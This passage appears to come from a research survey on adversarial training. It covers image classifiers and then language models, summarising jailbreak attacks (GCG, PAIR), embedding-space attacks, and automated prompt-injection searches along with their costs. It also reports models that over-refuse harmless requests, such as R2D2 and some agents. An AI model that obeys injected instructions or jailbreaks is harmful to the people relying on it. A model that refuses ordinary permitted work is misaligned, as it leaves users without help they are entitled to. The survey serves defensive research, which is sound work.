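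The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The remaining invalid images no longer clearly showed anything.

More than a quarter of the network's remaining errors are therefore on images that no longer fit their labels. More computation cannot fix these errors, and a network that matched the labels would arguably be wrong. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

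This problem may get worse as networks improve, since attacks on robust networks tend to give images features of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. They also found a training image of a horse that the ten-step attack had made look partly like a dog, so adversarial training may sometimes teach a network the wrong label.

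The experiment is too small to determine the exact limit. All three participants belonged to the research team, and every image came from an attack on a single network. The participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of their errors come from the tiny, blurry images rather than the attack. The 90.46% figure is an upper estimate because it would hold only if people made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. Its closeness to the 90% plateau could be a coincidence.

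### Scaling without adversarial training

A more recent study seems to show larger gains from scale, but it measures something else. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet pictures altered by changing colours, overlaying geometric patterns and adding objects, and on collections of corrupted photographs and artistic drawings. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong.

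This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But larger models usually train on more images, so each figure includes part of the other factor's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of model size was still 12.5 points, but the effect of data fell to 0.5.

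The quality of the data may matter more than this suggests. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models did almost as well, but were trained on about 155 times as many images. The models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selecting the images.

These are black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't use the network's weights or gradients. The changes can be large and obvious, and nobody searches for the worst one. A network can handle such changes well and still fail completely against AutoAttack. The 36 models were not adversarially trained, so the results give little evidence about what extra computation would add to adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest testing whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

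### The records in late 2026

The best results still seem to be from 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 models on RobustBench in July and found none newer than 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues still hold the CIFAR-10 record, at 73.71%.

One entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but it probably isn't more robust. It is the same network with an add-on called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's features after training. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and one of these reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the network without the add-on. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where an adapted attack reduced a MeanSparse network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench.

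Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen along with robust accuracy. The original network from Mądry's group has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, while the current record holder has 93.68% and 73.71%. But the best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on clean images, about six points more than the record holder.

On ImageNet, the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's survey is 62.12%, which may be too high because that network also uses MeanSparse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a higher score, 71.0%, which the survey does not list. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, they trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. The previous record was 59.6%, and the largest earlier networks had about 200 million weights. The gain is much larger than the 2023 power law would suggest, but the researchers changed the model, the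 data and the training method together.

They could do this partly because they used a weak attack for most of the training. The network first trains for a long time on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a one-step attack. It then trains briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. Wang and colleagues tested this schedule on a smaller transformer, using ImageNet's own training images. Shrinking the images cut computation by about 75% and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.5% to 52.5%.

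Using three attack steps instead of one in the long first stage doubled the computation needed for training but left robust accuracy at 52.5% and slightly lowered clean accuracy, from 73.0% to 71.8%. Without the short second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. Using one step in the second stage as well gave a robust accuracy of 50.6%, so the extra attack steps were worth the added computation only at the end of training.

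## Experiments with language models

Adversarial training takes far more computation for text than for pictures. An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a token, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed list. The attacker can use gradients to find promising replacements, but has to run the model on each one to see whether it works. If the list has 32,000 tokens and the attacker may add 20 of them to a request, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions.

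Many of these attacks try to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, so lower is better. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts the passes needed to train against such attacks. Its baseline is R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains against the GCG attack, which tests 512 candidate changes at every step. R2D2 runs five steps per example, which takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, compared with 20 passes in total for a ten-step attack on an image. R2D2 shortens the GCG attack, which can take hundreds of thousands of passes in full.

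### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, which an attacker can change slightly. The changed vectors no longer correspond to any text, but PGD can attack embeddings the same way it attacks pixels. Researchers had already trained BERT, an older language model, against such attacks, mostly to improve its accuracy on language-understanding tasks, though this made training take longer. Elimadi's robust copy of GPT-2 Small was also trained against attacks on embeddings.

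Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to know whether this training protects a chat model against attacks made of real text. For a harmful request x, a safe answer y ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer ŷ, their attack takes ten steps of

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

where f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer. The budget for each token is usually 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Their first method, CAT, then minimises

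−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′)

The first two terms make the safe answer more likely under attack and the harmful one less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations (x′, y′) so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version f₀ and minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

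h = log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one should rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, compared with the original model. Overshooting the target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting too far.

R2D2 took 165,632,000 passes in total, 299 times as many as CAPO's 552,960. Part of this difference arises because R2D2 generated 64,000 attacks and CAPO generated 23,040. With equal numbers of attacks, R2D2 would have taken about 108 times as many passes. At the speeds that Xhonneux and colleagues measured for a model with seven billion weights on one A100 GPU, R2D2's run would take about 36 days and CAPO's would take 19 minutes.

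The table gives some of their results. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10.

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 40% | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% |
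| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, embedding attack | 5% | 10% | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected every model against GCG, but protected them unevenly against PAIR. CAT made no difference for Phi-3-mini and little for Mistral. PAIR rewords the whole request, which probably moves it much further than the small perturbations used in training. The models also became less useful in conversation, with MT-Bench scores 7% to 24% lower. Because attacking a language model takes so much computation, each attack result is based on 40 requests, and a single request changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

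Xhonneux and colleagues also tried training with a single attack step, which by their count cuts the passes per example from 24 to 6. On Gemma, a two-billion-weight model, this lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. However, MMLU fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. GCG differs from the attack used in training, so the model hadn't merely learned to resist that attack. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one type of test.

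### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. It perturbs the vectors H that an inner layer produces and minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over Δ of L(f(x; H + Δ), y)

where f(x; H + Δ) is the model's output when the perturbed vectors replace the original ones. According to He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, an eight-step attack of this kind still takes about two-thirds of the training computation. Even a free attack would therefore make training only three times as fast.

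He and colleagues use an idea from circuit research to reduce the computation needed for the attack. They score many of the model's neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, then remove the lowest-scoring quarter from a copy of the model. They use the smaller copy to generate perturbations and train the full model on them, which reduces computation by about 20%. They also freeze the model's weights and train only a small correction to its internal vectors. The correction has to cover a whole stretch of attacked tokens because attention carries perturbations from earlier tokens to the last one.

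Together, the two changes reduce computation by 29.6%, with a loss of robustness that He and colleagues call moderate. They tested language models that classify text, so the saving may not carry over to chat models.

### Does the robustness carry over to real text?

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG across several versions of Gemma. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Embedding attacks without a budget still broke every model they trained.

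*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives theoretical reasons why training on embedding perturbations provides some protection against harmful prompts in real text. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, add some real-text attacks to embedding-based training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT's running time is close to that of CAT and CAPO.

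*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. Chen and colleagues added ten adjustable embeddings to each injected instruction and trained Llama 3.1 8B against five or ten attack steps. Ready-made injections then succeeded on 2.2% to 7.0% of examples, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text. More attack steps helped, but in the worst case accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped from 46.7% to 25.9%.

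This doesn't settle the question, because ready-made injections are a poor test. The model that failed on 1.8% of them failed 89.1% of the time against a search that could try 800 injections per example. Chen and colleagues didn't run that search on the embedding-trained models. Their embedding attack also differs from the one Xhonneux and colleagues tested, because it adds new vectors instead of slightly changing existing ones. The evidence for carry-over is fairly good for GCG, mixed for reworded requests and close to absent for prompt injection.

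### Training on real text

Chen and colleagues returned to real text for their main method. For each training example, a language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores the responses and suggests improvements. After 30 rounds, the model in training learns from the best of the 240 attempts. With 19,157 examples, the search alone requires it to generate 4.6 million responses. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, and there were additional charges for the other two language models.

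They then saved the injections and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 56 GPU-hours without searching for new ones. Zheng and colleagues had reused perturbations across epochs when training image classifiers, but here the injections carried over to a different model.

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. The older loss keeps the model's behaviour on injected text close to that of its undefended version, which is a problem because the undefended version follows the injection. The new loss keeps it close to the undefended version's behaviour on the same text without the injection, and needs no extra passes. CAPO already ran its original model on unattacked prompts, because training was unstable otherwise.

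The table shows the success rate of the 800-attempt search:

| Model | Fixed injections, old loss | Searched injections, old loss | Searched injections, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fresh attacks | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, saved attacks | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |

With the old loss, saved attacks improved Qwen's robustness much less than fresh attacks improved Llama's, but with the new loss the two models ended up about equally robust. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed for either model. Chen and colleagues have released the defended models and their undefended counterparts, so someone could repeat Elimadi's comparison of features and circuits on models at least 60 times as large.

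### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without a test on harmless requests. No GCG attack succeeded against R2D2, but it answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands. For instance, it refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". It also complied with 12.5% of harmful requests when they were phrased politely, without any attack.

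Standard tests of ability can miss over-refusal. Researchers normally run MMLU without chat formatting, and a model that refuses too much in conversation can behave normally without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions. The Zephyr model they trained against embedding attacks refused 217, although it had answered nearly all the harmless requests, and none of their other models refused more than 20. CAT also made Phi-3-mini refuse about a third of harmless requests, so attacking embeddings during training doesn't prevent over-refusal.

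Over-refusal still affects comparisons in 2026. In tests by Chen and colleagues on DTaP, a benchmark of agent tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 followed 2.2% of injections and completed 58.2% of tasks, while the Qwen model they defended followed 7.6% and completed 74.5%. On 60 harmless tasks in another benchmark, Opus completed 42 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 50. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus's shortfall to refusals. Ranking these models by attack success alone would give a different order from a ranking that also counted completed tasks.

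### Adversarial training of deployed models

OpenAI now trains its production models adversarially. Its July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), describes a separate model trained only to attack. This model learns by playing against a group of defender models that train at the same time, and OpenAI then uses its attacks to train the models it releases. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. It used computation "on the same scale as some of our largest RL post-training runs". The announcement gives no FLOPs, GPU-hours or price, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of robustness per model.

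GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with these attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind a user types in. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of such attacks, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that the training did not affect the model's ordinary abilities or its results on tests for over-refusal.

One weakness of the 0.05% figure is that the attacker in the test also supplied the training attacks. The scenarios were new, but a different attacker might succeed more often. Chen and colleagues independently tested GPT-5.5, whose training used earlier versions of the attacker. Their 800-attempt search succeeded on 11.3% of 80 agent tasks against GPT-5.5 and 8.8% against their own much smaller Qwen, a difference of two tasks.

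A company can spread the cost of an attacker by reusing it across many models. In an earlier post about its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI listed the scale of its computing among the advantages it wants to use in defence. In Meyers's thesis, by contrast, attackers have the computational advantage. Attacks on language models also cost money. The average successful attack on Chen and colleagues' Qwen cost $34.90, up from $5.92 for the same model with the older defence.

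### Spending computation on each query instead

Zaremba and colleagues (2025) proposed letting a model reason for longer before it answers, a defence that needs no adversarial training. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning pushed the success rate of several text attacks towards zero. It did much less against altered images. Pictures designed to fool another company's model fooled an OpenAI reasoning model 46% of the time, and still 39% at the longest reasoning shown.

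McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. They compared three versions of LLaVA (a model that answers questions about pictures) that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each picture contained text that the attacker wanted the model to repeat, and the attacker could also alter the pixels by up to 16/255. Some prompts included an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The last two columns give the attacker's loss after about 300 steps, where a higher loss means the attack was harder to carry out.

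| Model | Average score under attack on four other tasks | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary | 1.0 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| LLaVA, some adversarial training | 20.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA, extensive adversarial training | 61.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. Each figure averages just two runs, but McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in a reasoning model, which gained much more from longer reasoning after they made its image-processing part robust. They also found that, to make the most robust LLaVA call a football a cube, the attacker needed a readable perturbation that made the ball look cuboid. The ball looked more convincingly cuboid when the prompt included a similar instruction.

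On this evidence, reasoning can't replace adversarial training against strong image attacks. Reasoning alone works better for text, where the choice between the two depends partly on cost, because adversarial training costs the same however many people use the model, while reasoning adds to the cost of every query.

CAPO gives a break-even point that doesn't depend on the model's size. Its 552,960 passes cover at most 128 tokens each. Xhonneux and colleagues train only small added matrices and leave the original weights frozen, so a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward one. Generating a token takes one token's worth of forward computation. If the alternative is 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning per query, the costs are equal after

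552,960 × 128 / 1,000 ≈ 71,000 queries

When researchers report training in GPU-hours, the calculation also needs a generation speed. The table assumes speeds of 5,000 tokens per second per GPU for Llama 3.1 8B and 1,500 for Qwen3.6-27B. It also assumes the same 128 tokens for R2D2. It leaves out the compute Chen and colleagues used for the other language models.

| Training | Queries to break even, 1,000 extra tokens each |
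|---|---|
| CAPO | 71,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, saved attacks | 300,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, fresh attacks | 5.2 million |
| R2D2 | 21 million |

A service with a million queries a day would pass all of these break-even points within about three weeks. CAPO and R2D2 would probably break even sooner in money than in FLOPs, because GPUs are less efficient when they generate tokens one at a time.

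Two things could make reasoning more favourable compared with training. If only one query in a hundred involves untrusted text and needs the extra reasoning, every figure in the table becomes a hundred times larger. Training also usually has to be repeated. OpenAI trained progressively stronger attackers over six months and used them for each new production model, so a developer on that schedule would have to break even again with every release.
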